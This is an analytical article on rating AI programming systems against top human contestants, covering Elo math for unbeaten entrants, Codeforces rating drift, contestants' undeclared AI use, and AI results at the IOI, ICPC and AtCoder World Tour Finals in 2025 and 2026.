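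During the streak, the rating mostly reflects the number of wins. A system slightly better than Benq that got lucky ten times and a system that no human could ever beat would both be rated 4670. rng_58 estimates that the latest contest supplies a quarter of a new rating, but this can't distinguish the two systems, because a first place has no finite performance rating.

The rule that a winner always gains points is deliberate. Under MikeMirzayanov's first post about the rating system, a user asked why the site didn't seed people in order of rating. Another replied that the top seed could then never finish better than expected, so they could only lose points. With Elo probabilities, even an overwhelming favourite has a seed slightly above 1, so finishing first is still better than expected.

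The figure of 60 depends on whether the calculation leaves contestants out of their own field, and public versions of the code differ on this. *Codeforces Rating Calculator* (cheran-senthil, 2019) adapts Mirzayanov's program to the formula then in use. It leaves the contestant out both when it computes the seed and when it searches for R, as the derivation above requires. It also downloads the rating changes from real rounds and prints any that differ from its predictions by more than two points, which makes it a reasonable guide to what the site did in 2019.

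The Haskell module *Codeforces.Virtual.RatingCalculator*, on Hackage, leaves the contestant out of the seed but keeps them in the field during the search, so the winner must in effect also outrank a copy of themselves. If E is 0.1, this version gives a gain of about 267 points, compared with 62 in cheran-senthil's, and the gain grows with the winner's lead. Two programs that give similar results for ordinary contestants can therefore differ by hundreds of points for an unbeaten one.

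### How much a run of wins proves

For an unbeaten entrant, a bound on its chance of winning is easier to interpret than a rating. If an AI wins each contest with probability p, it wins n in a row with probability pⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can reject any p for which that probability is below 5%, which leaves

p ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table shows each bound as a rating, calculated with the formula for first places and assuming that the rivals are the ten highest-rated humans of May 2026.

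| Wins | Lower bound on the chance of winning | Lower bound on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 3470 |
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 3890 |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 4165 |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 4495 |

These bounds are one-sided, so they are slightly higher than the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval.

One win over the ten best humans is consistent with a rating of 3470, about the same as the seventh-best human's. Three wins put the AI slightly above Benq's 3792. If Benq and VivaciousAubergine didn't take part, every rating in the last column would drop by about 115 points, and three wins would no longer put the AI above Benq.

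Strong evidence takes a long time to collect. If Codeforces held three rounds a month open to Division 1, fifty-nine of them would take more than a year and a half. The AtCoder World Tour Finals, which gather leading contestants in one place, happen once a year.

The calculation assumes that the contests are independent and comparable. Contests by the same problem-setters in the same style may all suit one system, so ten wins in them are weak evidence that it would win a contest by someone else. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a long streak may combine the results of several systems. The bound is also invalid if the developer publishes only the wins.

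Counting every defeated rival as a separate win would be a worse mistake. It would treat one victory over 600 people as 600 independent wins and raise the lower bound from 5% to 99.5%. *Analyzing rating formulas*, a Codeforces post, points out that the outcome of one contest against 600 people varies much more than the outcome of 600 separate matches. Everyone in the contest faces the same problems, so an entrant who has a good day does better against all 600 rivals at once.

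In 2026 an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder finals, one for exact algorithms and one for open-ended optimization, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). From two wins in two contests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the system's chance of winning such a contest is at least 22%, and this assumes that two quite different kinds of contest are comparable.

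But the bound is based only on who came first. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that the AI scored 8,300 points in the algorithm division and the best human scored 4,300. A small change in luck could reverse a narrow win, but probably not this one. The margin makes the result considerably stronger evidence than the count alone, though turning it into a probability would require knowing how much such margins vary between finals.

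### Luck at the top of the list

The human ratings in this comparison are uncertain too. A rating reflects both ability and recent luck, and the top-rated contestant is probably above average in both. If the ten best contestants were equally strong and each rating had a standard error of 84 points (the earlier estimate for an established contestant), the leader would still be about 130 points above the group's average by chance.

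Real contestants differ in ability, so the leader's rating overstates their ability by less than it would if all contestants were equally able. The size of the overstatement depends on how quickly the number of contestants falls as ratings rise. In 2024, about 715 active users were rated 2400 or more and about 60 were rated 3000 or more, a twelvefold drop over 600 points. At any high rating, there are therefore more slightly weaker people who have been lucky than slightly stronger people who have been unlucky. If the number keeps falling at the same rate and the errors follow a normal distribution, the average overstatement is the square of the standard error times that rate, or 84² × 0.0041, which is about 30 points.

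That is an average, and individual ratings can move much further. Between mid-May and 26 May 2026, maroonrk rose from 3361 to 3521 and from ninth place to fifth. Tourist's rating rose from 3565 in April 2024 to 4009 that September, then fell to 3428 by May 2026. Changes in form and in the opposition must account for some of this, but comparing an AI with the highest rating any human has ever held means comparing it with a person at an unusually lucky moment.

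A lucky rating can also last, because someone who stops entering rounds after reaching a peak keeps that rating, while those who keep competing tend to drop. Benq's 3792 may be accurate, but Benq appears not to have competed this spring, so the rating hasn't been tested recently. The 145-point gap between Benq and VivaciousAubergine is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 119, so it is far from certain which of them is stronger.

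This luck also affects the AI's rating, which developers calculate from the ratings of the people it finishes among. If those people are overrated by 30 points, the AI will be too.

### The best human and the best human present

Some contests exclude most of the strongest programmers by design, so winning one doesn't show that a system can outscore every human. During the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a system that Ginsburg describes scored 535.4 points out of 600, against 498.27 for the best student. The contestants were the best school-age programmers their countries could send, and most of the people on the Codeforces list are too old to take part.

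Even when all the best people compete, winning the contest is harder than finishing ahead of the best single competitor. By the formula for first places, Benq would win only about a third of contests against the other nine in the May top ten, and an AI exactly as strong as Benq would win about a quarter of contests against all ten. Winning or losing a single contest is therefore poor evidence of whether an AI is stronger or weaker than the best individual.

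Finals such as AtCoder's make absences less of a problem by bringing qualifiers together. But with 12 finalists, the best human of the day comes from a small group, and the comparison leaves out anyone who didn't qualify or chose not to travel.

### When every problem is solved

An AI that solves every problem in a contest has reached the top of that contest's scale. An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025), and another solved every problem in AtCoder's algorithm division in 2026. Their scores would have been the same even if they had been able to solve much harder problems.

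A rating fitted to problem difficulty has no finite value for a perfect score either, and the lower bound can be low. In a contest with six problems rated 2000, 2400, 2700, 3000, 3300 and 3500, a contestant rated 3225 would solve all six about 5% of the time if success on each were independent. A perfect score would therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the contestant's rating is above 3225, and every rating in the May top ten is higher than 3225.

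Adding more problems of the same kind raises the lower bound on the rating slowly. Solving ten out of ten problems rated 3500 would give a lower bound of about 3680, and solving 59 out of 59 would give about 4010. Some of those problems may also be harder than their rating suggests, because the Codeforces difficulty scale stops at 3500.

A problem that no human solves has the same defect in reverse, because no finite difficulty fits it best. According to The Decoder, none of the 12 AtCoder finalists solved problems C or E. If the finalists were equally strong and their attempts independent, 12 failures would put each finalist's chance of solving such a problem below 22%. That would make its difficulty at least 220 points above their ratings, but it could also be 2,000 points above. If an AI solves such a problem, the result gives only lower bounds on the problem's difficulty and the AI's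 skill, which isn't enough to measure the distance between the AI and the humans.

When a system solves every problem, its solving times still give some information about its ability. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that on earlier AtCoder contests the system typically solved everything in under an hour. In the 2026 final it solved A, B and C about as quickly, but it didn't solve D until about three hours into the contest, and it solved E later still. The delays are better evidence of the system's limits than the perfect scores are, because they identify problems that were hard for it. But speed also depends on how much computing power OpenAI used, and solving an easy problem faster doesn't show that a system could solve a harder one.

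An open-ended task has no such ceiling. After the optimization contest at the same finals, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, though he stressed how uncertain this was. An estimate like this expresses a lead over the best humans in days of their work, without extending the Elo curve beyond them.

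## Does a rating mean the same thing from year to year?

We can compare an AI's rating with a human record from another year only if a rating of 3500 represented the same ability then as it does today. The Elo model can't guarantee this, because it determines only the differences between ratings. If Codeforces added 100 points to everyone's rating overnight, no one could detect the change from later contest results.

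Rating drift is a change over time in the ability that a given rating stands for. Inflation means the same rating stands for less ability than before, and deflation means it stands for more. To measure drift, a researcher needs contestants or problems that appear in both years, and has to assume that something about them stayed constant. Someone rated 2400 in 2020 and 2500 in 2025 may have improved by 100 points, or the scale may have inflated by 100 points while their ability stayed the same. Real progress can also go undetected, because a Codeforces rating doesn't move when the whole pool improves by the same amount, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On*.

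### How the scale spread out

Every contestant started at 1500 in February 2010. vepifanov won the first round and finished it with 1600, then the highest rating on the site. *First Ever Users to Reach Some Rating Milestones* (orz, 2022) uses Codeforces data to list the first ten people to reach each multiple of 50 points. The table combines that list with later announcements, including MikeMirzayanov's *Congratulations* (2024) to tourist and warmingcium's *Congratulations* (2025) to jiangly.

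| Rating | First to reach it | Tenth to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Petr, April 2010 | June 2010 |
| 2500 | tourist, April 2011 | November 2011 |
| 3000 | tourist, July 2012 | April 2016 |
| 3500 | tourist, by August 2015 | by June 2022 |
| 4000 | tourist, August 2024 | only two people by January 2025 |

Much of the early rise in top ratings came from the scale spreading out. Petr passed 2000 in April 2010 and 3000 in December 2014. If that 1000-point gain were all improvement, the Petr of 2014 would finish ahead of the Petr of 2010 in 316 contests out of 317. More likely, he was already far better than most of the field in 2010, and it took years of results for the formula to move the ratings that far apart.

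Top ratings jumped again in 2015. Five people reached 2800 in Codeforces' first five years, and five more did so between April and June 2015. Three people had reached 3000 by the end of 2014, and seven more did so between December 2015 and April 2016. Codeforces changed its rating formula in 2015, and rng_58 called the change significant. So many leading contestants probably didn't improve that much within a year, so ratings from before and after 2015 can't safely be compared.

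MikeMirzayanov adjusted the new formula within weeks. At first, the correction that stops the top group from gaining points could take any number of points from each contestant. After a round on 25 October 2015, he limited the deduction to about 10 points per contestant.

### Points that newcomers leave behind

These corrections remove points from the pool after almost every round. neal (2018) added up the rating changes in one Division 1 round and found that its 500 participants had lost 5,383 points in total, an average of about 10.8 each. Another user then checked 26 recent rounds and found that the average change was negative in all of them. In 20 of those rounds it was between −10 and −11, which is what the formula produces when the top-group correction reaches its limit.

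Ratings should therefore have been falling, but a commenter pointed out that the number of people rated 2900 or more had grown from 4, when Codeforces introduced the legendary grandmaster title, to 36. neal suggested that newcomers were making up the loss. Someone who starts at 1500, falls to 1200 and never returns leaves 300 points with the other contestants, enough to offset a 10.5-point loss in each of about 29 contest entries.

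In May 2020, MikeMirzayanov lowered the starting rating to 1400, partly so that new accounts would add fewer points. He also wanted to spare beginners from seeing their rating fall after every contest, which tempted them to open new accounts. The site now displays a new account's rating as 0 and adds bonuses of 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points over its first six rounds. The bonuses total 1400, so after the sixth round the displayed rating matches the one the formula uses. The beginner's account described earlier appeared to climb from 0 to 991 in its first six contests, but in the site's calculations it fell from 1400 to 991. The 409 points it lost went to other contestants or disappeared in the corrections.

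The starting rating largely determines the level of the whole scale. If nothing else changed and all the older accounts eventually left, ratings would settle about 100 points lower than under the old rule, even though contestants were no less skilled.

The number of newcomers has varied too. MikeMirzayanov reported that the number of participants in rated rounds grew by almost a third in 2019. Many more beginners joined during the pandemic. In a Division 2 round in February 2019, 6,141 people solved the easiest problem, compared with 13,356 in a Division 2 round two years later.

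Even a small imbalance in rating points matters if it recurs. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) describes this problem in football, where clubs join and leave each league every season. A small surplus of points from each season's changes adds up to a noticeable drift over 25 seasons, and most leagues play too few international matches to correct it. Codeforces divisions are more closely linked than football leagues, because contestants move between divisions and some rounds combine them.

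### Tests for inflation and deflation

Growth in the number of contestants could explain part of the increase from 4 to 36 people without any inflation, because more people pass a fixed rating when more people join. In 2024, about twelve times as many active users were rated above 2400 as above 3000. If the number of users falls at that rate as ratings rise, doubling the number of contestants at every level raises the tenth-best rating by about 167 points. The new tenth-best contestant really is that much better than the old one, so the higher rating isn't drift. But three years of growth at the 2019 rate would raise the count from 4 to only 9 or 10. The rest of the increase could come from inflation, real improvement or the wider spread of ratings after 2015.

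Tracking the rating at a fixed rank has a similar weakness. The tenth-ranked contestant had a rating of at least 3449 in April 2024 and 3345 in mid-May 2026. Deflation could explain the drop, but so could a few strong contestants retiring.

A better test follows the same people over time. In April 2020, -is-this-fft- checked a popular theory that beginners who joined during lockdown were pushing up everyone else's ratings. The test compared the month from 12 March 2020 with a month in autumn 2019 with the same mix of rated rounds. For users who had entered at least three contests in each month, it compared ratings at the start of the month with ratings at the end. The two months looked similar, and -is-this-fft- saw no serious inflation.

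This design removes the effect of people joining and leaving, and also of ordinary improvement, as long as the same people improve at the same pace in both months. But people who were stuck at home may have practised more, which would look like inflation. A month is also too short to detect slow drift, since 150 points over four years is only about 3 points a month, far less than the normal variation in one person's rating.

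Other comparisons seemed to show deflation after 2020. Among contestants rated near 1525 in March 2022, several had entered more than 300 rounds, and all of those had reached their highest rating by mid-2020. Deflation would explain this, but so would the way they were selected, because people who have competed for many years and now hold a middling rating will include many who were once better.

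The chess site Lichess has a more stable reference point in its Maia bots, programs trained to play like humans of various levels. A forum post, *why is there rating deflation on lichess*, reported that three of them had each lost more than 100 points in three years. If the bots hadn't changed, this suggests deflation, although the people who choose to play against them may have changed or learned the bots' weaknesses.

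An unchanged AI model could serve the same purpose on Codeforces, but the results so far are hard to interpret. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found larger drops on newer contests for some models than for others. A shift in the whole scale would have lowered all the models' results by about the same amount, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

### Undeclared AI use

Contestants who secretly use AI can shift the scale in a new way. Suppose an honest contestant rated 2000 would have finished 500th, but drops to 600th because 100 lower-rated accounts use AI and finish ahead. Given the rating distribution above, the contestant's performance rating falls by about 44 points, and they lose about 11 rating points in the round.

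As the dishonest accounts' ratings rise, the formula predicts that they will finish ahead, and honest contestants stop losing points to them. But the honest contestants don't regain the points they lost, and new dishonest accounts can cause further losses. The same unaided ability then earns a lower rating than it did a few years earlier. An AI system placed in the same standings would also get a lower rating. That rating could still be compared fairly with those of honest contestants in the same rounds, but comparing it with an older human record would understate the system's ability.

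AI use by contestants also distorts estimates of how difficult problems are. Suppose 1,000 people rated 1500 attempt a problem with a true difficulty of 2500. About three should solve it. If another 20, or 2% of the group, get a solution from an AI, 23 succeed and the difficulty appears to be about 2150, which is 350 points too low. Any AI system later rated on that problem then gets less credit for solving it. AI use can also make a problem look harder than it is, when accounts that earned high ratings with AI fail on a problem that the AI can't solve.

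Codeforces had no rule restricting AI in contests until 14 September 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT. MikeMirzayanov's rule bans contestants from giving an AI any part of a problem to get code or a description of the solution, and from asking it to fix a rejected program. They may use it for translation, simple routine code and minor completions. The main evidence of cheating is still a match between two contestants' programs when the shared code wasn't public before the round. That method may miss cheating with an AI that writes a different program for each user.

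The Japanese contest site AtCoder went further. Its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* tightened the ban on AI in its beginner and regular contests but exempted its hardest series, for which AtCoder planned to choose only problems that AI couldn't solve. In October 2025, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* extended the ban to that series. The new rules prohibit generative AI except for translation with a prescribed prompt, and they restrict internet searches.

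*FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of measurements, covering 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025 and about 4.8 million entries. For cheating of any kind, Codeforces removed 2–3% of participants from the standings in Divisions 3 and 4, about 1.8% in Division 2 and 0.18% in Division 1. Removal rates didn't jump after the new rule, and they fell slightly in Divisions 2 and 3.

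Other signs did change. More of the accepted programs were written in Python, and more contestants solved problems at almost regular intervals, as a script might. Pan and colleagues consider these patterns consistent with automated help but not proof of it. Python may have become more popular for other reasons, and someone who solves only three problems can do so at even intervals by chance.

None of these figures measures how many rating points AI use has added or removed. In the earlier of its two announcements, AtCoder said the overall effect on its ratings was "not significant at present". AI use can still distort the standings in a single round. The Codeforces post *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants* complains that accounts that otherwise struggled suddenly solved a hard problem and pushed honest regulars down the standings.

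AI may also affect how much people learn between contests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* follows 10,419 Codeforces users and measures how closely their practice resembles AI-assisted work, which is marked by more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among users not linked to the two main in-person competitions, a resemblance one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller after ChatGPT's release. This compares users, so the ratings would not show a slowdown in learning that affected everyone equally.

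### What 150 points of drift would change

Suppose an AI earns a rating of 3950 in 2026, and someone compares it with tourist's 4009 from August 2024. The comparison depends on how the scale has moved in between:

| Drift since August 2024 | Tourist's record on the 2026 scale | AI's lead | AI's chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 points of inflation | 4159 | −209 | 23% |
| None | 4009 | −59 | 42% |
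| 150 points of deflation | 3859 | +91 | 63% |

The AI has the same rating in every row, but in one row it is clearly weaker than tourist was in 2024, and in another it is stronger. More contests would narrow the uncertainty in the AI's rating, but they wouldn't show which row is correct.

A drift of 150 points in about two years would be fast, but is plausible over longer periods. The Lichess bots lost more than 100 points in three years. Some designers build inflation into their formulas. The code published with *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* includes a constant for inflation of about 51 points a year, or about 150 in three years.

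Drift of this size matters only when two ratings are close. Google reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is 554 points below tourist's 4009. A 150-point shift in either direction would still leave the model more than 400 points behind.

### Ways to link the years

The simplest remedy is to compare an AI with people who took part in the same contests. OpenAI rated o3 this way in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, so o3's rating of 2724 reflects the scale as it was from December 2023 to August 2024, and the fairest comparison is with people's ratings from that period. Later drift in the scale won't change the order in which o3 and those people finished. But this approach can't compare an AI with a champion who retired before those contests.

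For that comparison, a researcher can recalculate every year's ratings together. Whole-History Rating, a method from the computer scientist Rémi Coulom, gives each player a separate rating for each date on which they competed. It then chooses all of these ratings at once to maximize

Σ log P(A beats B at time t) − Σ (r_i(t′) − r_i(t))² / (2w²(t′ − t))

The first sum covers every result and uses the Elo curve. The second penalizes large changes in each player's rating, r_i, between successive dates, t and t′. The constant w sets how quickly skill usually changes.

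On Codeforces, this method would treat each round as a set of two-player results. The data exist, since *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* used the site's full history up to October 2020, when more than 300,000 users had ratings. Because the method fits all the years together, later results can correct earlier ratings. If a newcomer's first ten contests show that they were never better than 1000, the method rates them near 1000 from the beginning, so nobody gains points from an inflated starting rating.

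But the method can't detect improvement that everyone shares. Adding the same number of points to every rating on a given date leaves the first sum unchanged, so the method picks the history with the smallest penalty, which is the one where ratings change least. If all contestants really improved by 30 points a year for five years, with little turnover, the method would show flat ratings and miss 150 points of progress. It therefore relies on contestants neither improving nor declining on average.

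Reusing old problems would allow a comparison between years without that assumption. Codeforces lets people attempt old rounds as "virtual" contests, so a researcher could recruit people now rated 2400 and give them 2018 rounds they have never seen. If they performed at 2550 on average against the 2018 standings, a rating of 2400 today would be equivalent to 2550 in 2018 on those problems. The result would include real progress, since techniques that were obscure in 2018 may now be widely taught. The participants would also need the same time limits and a reason to try as hard as they would in a rated round.

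The test is harder to run with AI models, which may have seen the old problems and their solutions in training. A researcher can instead keep a model unchanged and run it on each new round. But problem-setters may start avoiding problems that AI can solve easily. Um_nik, who has coordinated Codeforces rounds, says that the site doesn't require problems to be AI-proof, but three of the seven problem-setters whom Pan and colleagues interviewed would replace an easy problem that an AI could solve instantly. If enough problem-setters do this, an unchanged model will lose points even if human ratings keep the same meaning. Running several different models and retesting people on old problems would make such a change easier to recognise.

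## How have AI systems done in contests against the best humans?

When an AI system and the best human programmers take the same contest at the same time, their results are directly comparable, regardless of yearly changes in the rating scale or the shape of the Elo curve. In 2025, OpenAI systems placed second in a final for optimization specialists and sixth at an olympiad for school students, and they solved more problems than any team at the world championship for university students. In 2026, AI systems outscored every human at the olympiad and in both of AtCoder's finals.

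These results differ in who the humans were and how the AI took part. An official entrant competes under the organiser's rules and appears in the standings. A parallel participant attempts the problems during the contest, but the organiser doesn't rank it and may not supervise it. A later participant attempts them after the contest, when solutions may already be online.

### The 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics

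The 2025 IOI took place in Sucre, Bolivia, with the same limits on time and submissions as in 2024. Each of the six problems was worth up to 100 points, with partial credit for programs that handled only some of the inputs.

OpenAI's system competed online, in parallel with the human contestants. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI reported that it finished behind only five of the 330 humans and ahead of every other AI entrant (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, 2025). OpenAI combined several general-purpose models and did not train one for the olympiad.

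The system scored 533.29 points out of 600, and the best student, Hengxi Liu, scored 591.23, according to Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*. The system got full marks on three problems but only 65 on "Migrations" and 75.29 on "Triple Peaks". Liu got full marks on every problem except "Migrations".

The organisers did not supervise this run. According to the minutes of the olympiad's International Committee, IOI (2025), one company competed on site, where staff checked that its system had no internet access. The others competed online and were "verified only by the honour system". The committee required the online companies to state that nobody had checked their runs for human help. OpenAI's sixth place therefore depends on the company's own account of what its staff did.

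The invitations to AI companies had come out of sponsorship talks, and the full committee had not approved them. Sun Teck Tan, the IOI's president, first told the committee that two companies would compete remotely. He later told delegates from member countries that there were four, and that he could not guarantee that human intervention had been limited. IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) list OpenAI among the olympiad's new sponsors. AI companies also paid to take part, and the organisers refused to disclose the amounts.

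Several delegations objected to the secrecy. In a straw poll, a solid majority was "mostly okay" with the AI competition planned for the next day, on the understanding that this did not mean they supported future ones. Committee members worried most that AI would take attention away from the students. They required companies to wait a week before publishing results, submit their announcements for approval and not mention other AI companies. Hsu's comparison with the other AI entrants seems inconsistent with the last condition.

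### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

At the ICPC World Finals in Baku in September 2025, each team of three university students had one computer and five hours to solve 12 problems, with no partial credit. Penalty time broke ties, as in the ICPC-style rounds on Codeforces, but each wrong attempt on a problem the team later solved added 20 minutes instead of ten.

The table combines the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) with the companies' reports. Google DeepMind (2025) reported the result for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, who said that OpenAI's system solved 11 problems with its first answer and the hardest problem with its ninth.

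| Entrant | Problems solved | Submissions | Penalty time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 20 | Not stated |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 21 | 1,478 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | Not stated | 677 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 11 | 1,116 |

OpenAI's system solved one more problem than the winning team with one fewer submission, so it was not guessing more freely than the students. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last. The Decoder reported that, according to OpenAI, the system had the same problem file and the same five hours as the teams, and an official ICPC judge evaluated its programs in parallel with theirs. It could run code but had no internet access.

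Gemini worked remotely and started ten minutes after the teams. Google DeepMind said Gemini's result would have ranked second. That ranking holds even if Gemini's 677 minutes leave out penalties for wrong attempts, because it would have needed 22 penalties to fall behind Tokyo. Gemini also solved problem C, which the St. Petersburg team never attempted.

The winning team submitted its last correct program in minute 298 of 300, so it might have solved more problems with more time. The results show that OpenAI's system would have won under the contest's rules. They are weaker evidence that it could solve problems the students could not have solved at all.

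Bill Poucher, the ICPC's executive director, said in Google DeepMind's announcement that Gemini's success marked "a key moment" in defining AI tools and academic standards. OpenAI said a human team with its result would have placed first. Both companies attempted the same problem set, so their results count as one contest.

The ICPC is also a contest for students, and some of the strongest teams are no longer eligible. According to Universal Cup's *Wrap Up 2026 UCup Finals* (2026), a team of AI engineers from Silicon Valley won both contests at the finals of the Universal Cup, a separate team competition. The winners were Andrew He, Gennady Korotkevich (tourist on Codeforces) and Kevin Sun. A team of three former world champions came second. An AI that beats university teams wouldn't necessarily beat either of these teams.

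The ICPC scheduled its next World Finals for 15 to 20 November 2026 in Dubai. No AI company appears to have announced a result from them by early December.

### NVIDIA's system at the 2026 olympiad

*IOI 2026* (Zhong, 2026) reports that 375 students from 92 countries and territories competed at the 2026 IOI in Tashkent in August. The chip company NVIDIA ran its AI system in parallel with the contest, and the system outscored every student.

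In the system Ginsburg describes, a language model wrote 200 programs for each problem, and the system submitted ten, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The olympiad's grader returned a score for each subtask, a version of the problem with its own limits on the input. The system then gave the model some of its earlier programs with their scores, and the model wrote another 200.

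After four such rounds, the model wrote 1,000 programs in a fifth and final round. The system ran them on 100 test inputs it had generated and submitted the ten that ranked highest. It could therefore write up to 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest, while staying within the students' limit of 50 submissions.

The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once, or at most 7,600 chip-hours over the ten hours of competition. Ginsburg therefore presents the result as a comparison under equal limits on time and submissions, not equal resources. The IOI neither supervised the run nor included it in the rankings. Unlike OpenAI in 2025, NVIDIA trained its model specifically for programming contests and used the previous year's olympiad to choose its settings.

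The 2025 and 2026 results show how much a rank depends on the problems and the other contestants. OpenAI's 533.29 points were enough for sixth place in 2025, while a score of 535.4 beat everyone in 2026. The best student's score fell from 591.23 to 498.27 over that year, and the score needed for a gold medal fell from 438.3 to 361.12. The 2026 problems were probably harder for the students.

Luck also had some effect. NVIDIA later ran a standard version of the system five more times on the 2026 problems, with scores averaging 521.72 and ranging from 495.0 to 545.8. The worst run would have lost to the best student, who scored 498.27. The range suggests a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one run in seven would finish below the student's score.

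General-purpose models have since improved on these scores. By 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% on a benchmark of olympiad problems, at $5 to $7 per test, according to Vals AI's *IOI* (2026). The models attempted the problems after the contests were over, so they may have seen some of them in training, and they were not competing against students.

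### AtCoder's optimization contests

In a heuristic contest, contestants write programs to get the highest score on an optimization problem whose optimal solution is too hard to find. AtCoder invites leading specialists in these contests to the heuristic division of its World Tour Finals. In July 2025, an OpenAI system competed against 12 of them in an exhibition match in Tokyo.

The contest lasted ten hours. OpenAI's system led for most of it, but Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) overtook it near the end. Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and the system 1,654,675,725,406, a margin of about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025). The system finished ahead of every other human contestant.

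The standings on the day used only part of the test data, so Dębiak's win was not certain until AtCoder had run the remaining tests. The size of his 9.5% lead in points depended on the scoring formula, so it doesn't mean he was 9.5% better. A different formula could have put the same two programs' scores close together or far apart.

The system worked without human help for all ten hours, under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, did not reveal which model it used. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported that Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, had hardly slept during three days of contests. He said, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)". OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI had placed in the top three of a leading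 programming or mathematics contest.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, reported that its ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, held before the next finals, ahead of 804 human participants. The agent used several companies' language models and $1,300 worth of computing. Sakana AI concluded that AI agents could now match or exceed top human experts at complex tasks that need extended reasoning.

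That conclusion is broad to draw from one contest. Who an entrant beats is more informative than how many people it beats, and the best specialists don't enter every online contest. But ALE-Agent competed during the contest and finished first in AtCoder's standings, so its win is better documented than the olympiad results. Such a system is also cheap enough for many companies and some individuals to run.

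In 2026, AtCoder extended the heuristic final to two days. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants worked on one problem and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. They could not submit from 22:00 on the first day to 08:00 on the second, but the rules on the contest page did not ban working overnight, so an AI system could have continued while its opponents slept.

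AtCoder decided the final ranking by running each contestant's last program on new inputs, so an entrant couldn't win by tuning a program to the inputs used for the provisional scores. The human field was strong. For example, the Japanese finalist eijirou had an AtCoder rating of 3281, according to AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026).

Understanding AI reported that the organisers chose a problem intended to favour humans, but OpenAI's system still won. Psyho wrote that it had "completely demolished" the human competitors. Neither OpenAI nor AtCoder has said how much computing power the system used, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from better ideas and how much from trying more ideas.

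### The 2026 algorithm final

The algorithm division was held the next day, with 12 human finalists and seven hours to solve five problems. No other direct contest has come as close to testing what a Codeforces rating is supposed to measure, because the problems had exact solutions and the finalists were among the best individual programmers in the world.

The point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) help to interpret the gap between the AI's 8,300 points and the best human's 4,300:

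| Problem | Points | Solved by OpenAI's system | Solved by the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1,500 | Yes | No |
| D | 2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 2,500 | Yes | No |

The last column is inferred from the score, since no human solved C or E and a score of 4,300 requires A, B and D. The best human, who competed as tour1st, solved one of the two problems that held up the AI for hours, but not C, which was worth fewer points. With two more hours, a finalist who had spent most of the contest on D might also have solved C. The gap of five problems to three is therefore partly a difference in speed.

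The gap was still large. Two hours into the contest, no human had solved more than one problem, according to The Decoder. By then the system had failed several times at problems D and E. Those failures had little effect on its standing, because AtCoder adds five minutes of penalty time for each wrong attempt and uses penalty time only to break ties.

Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let the model use more computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access. Minaiev said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. According to Psyho, earlier AI systems either solved hard problems quickly or not at all, but this one made progress after hours of failure.

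AtCoder called both matches exhibitions and kept its ordinary prizes. It also promised 600,000 yen to any finalist who beat the AI and came first. Nobody did, and at the award ceremony the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. OpenAI again sponsored the event, which is a reason to want independent evidence of the conditions, although AtCoder's staff ran the contest and the finalists competed at the same time.

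Understanding AI wrote that this was probably the last time humans had a realistic chance of beating top AI models in a programming contest. One final in each division isn't enough to establish that, but companies have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and the finalists are unlikely to have improved as fast.

### Why heuristic and algorithm results differed

In 2025, OpenAI's system nearly won the heuristic final, but according to Understanding AI, the company's models were not good enough to compete in the algorithm division. A year later, OpenAI won both. One likely reason for the gap in 2025 is that the two kinds of contest provide different feedback.

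In a heuristic contest, every valid program gets a score, so an entrant can make a small change, keep it if the score rises, and repeat this many times. That suits a system that can write and test programs without getting tired. In most algorithm contests, a program that is almost right earns nothing, and a "wrong answer" verdict gives little idea of what to change.

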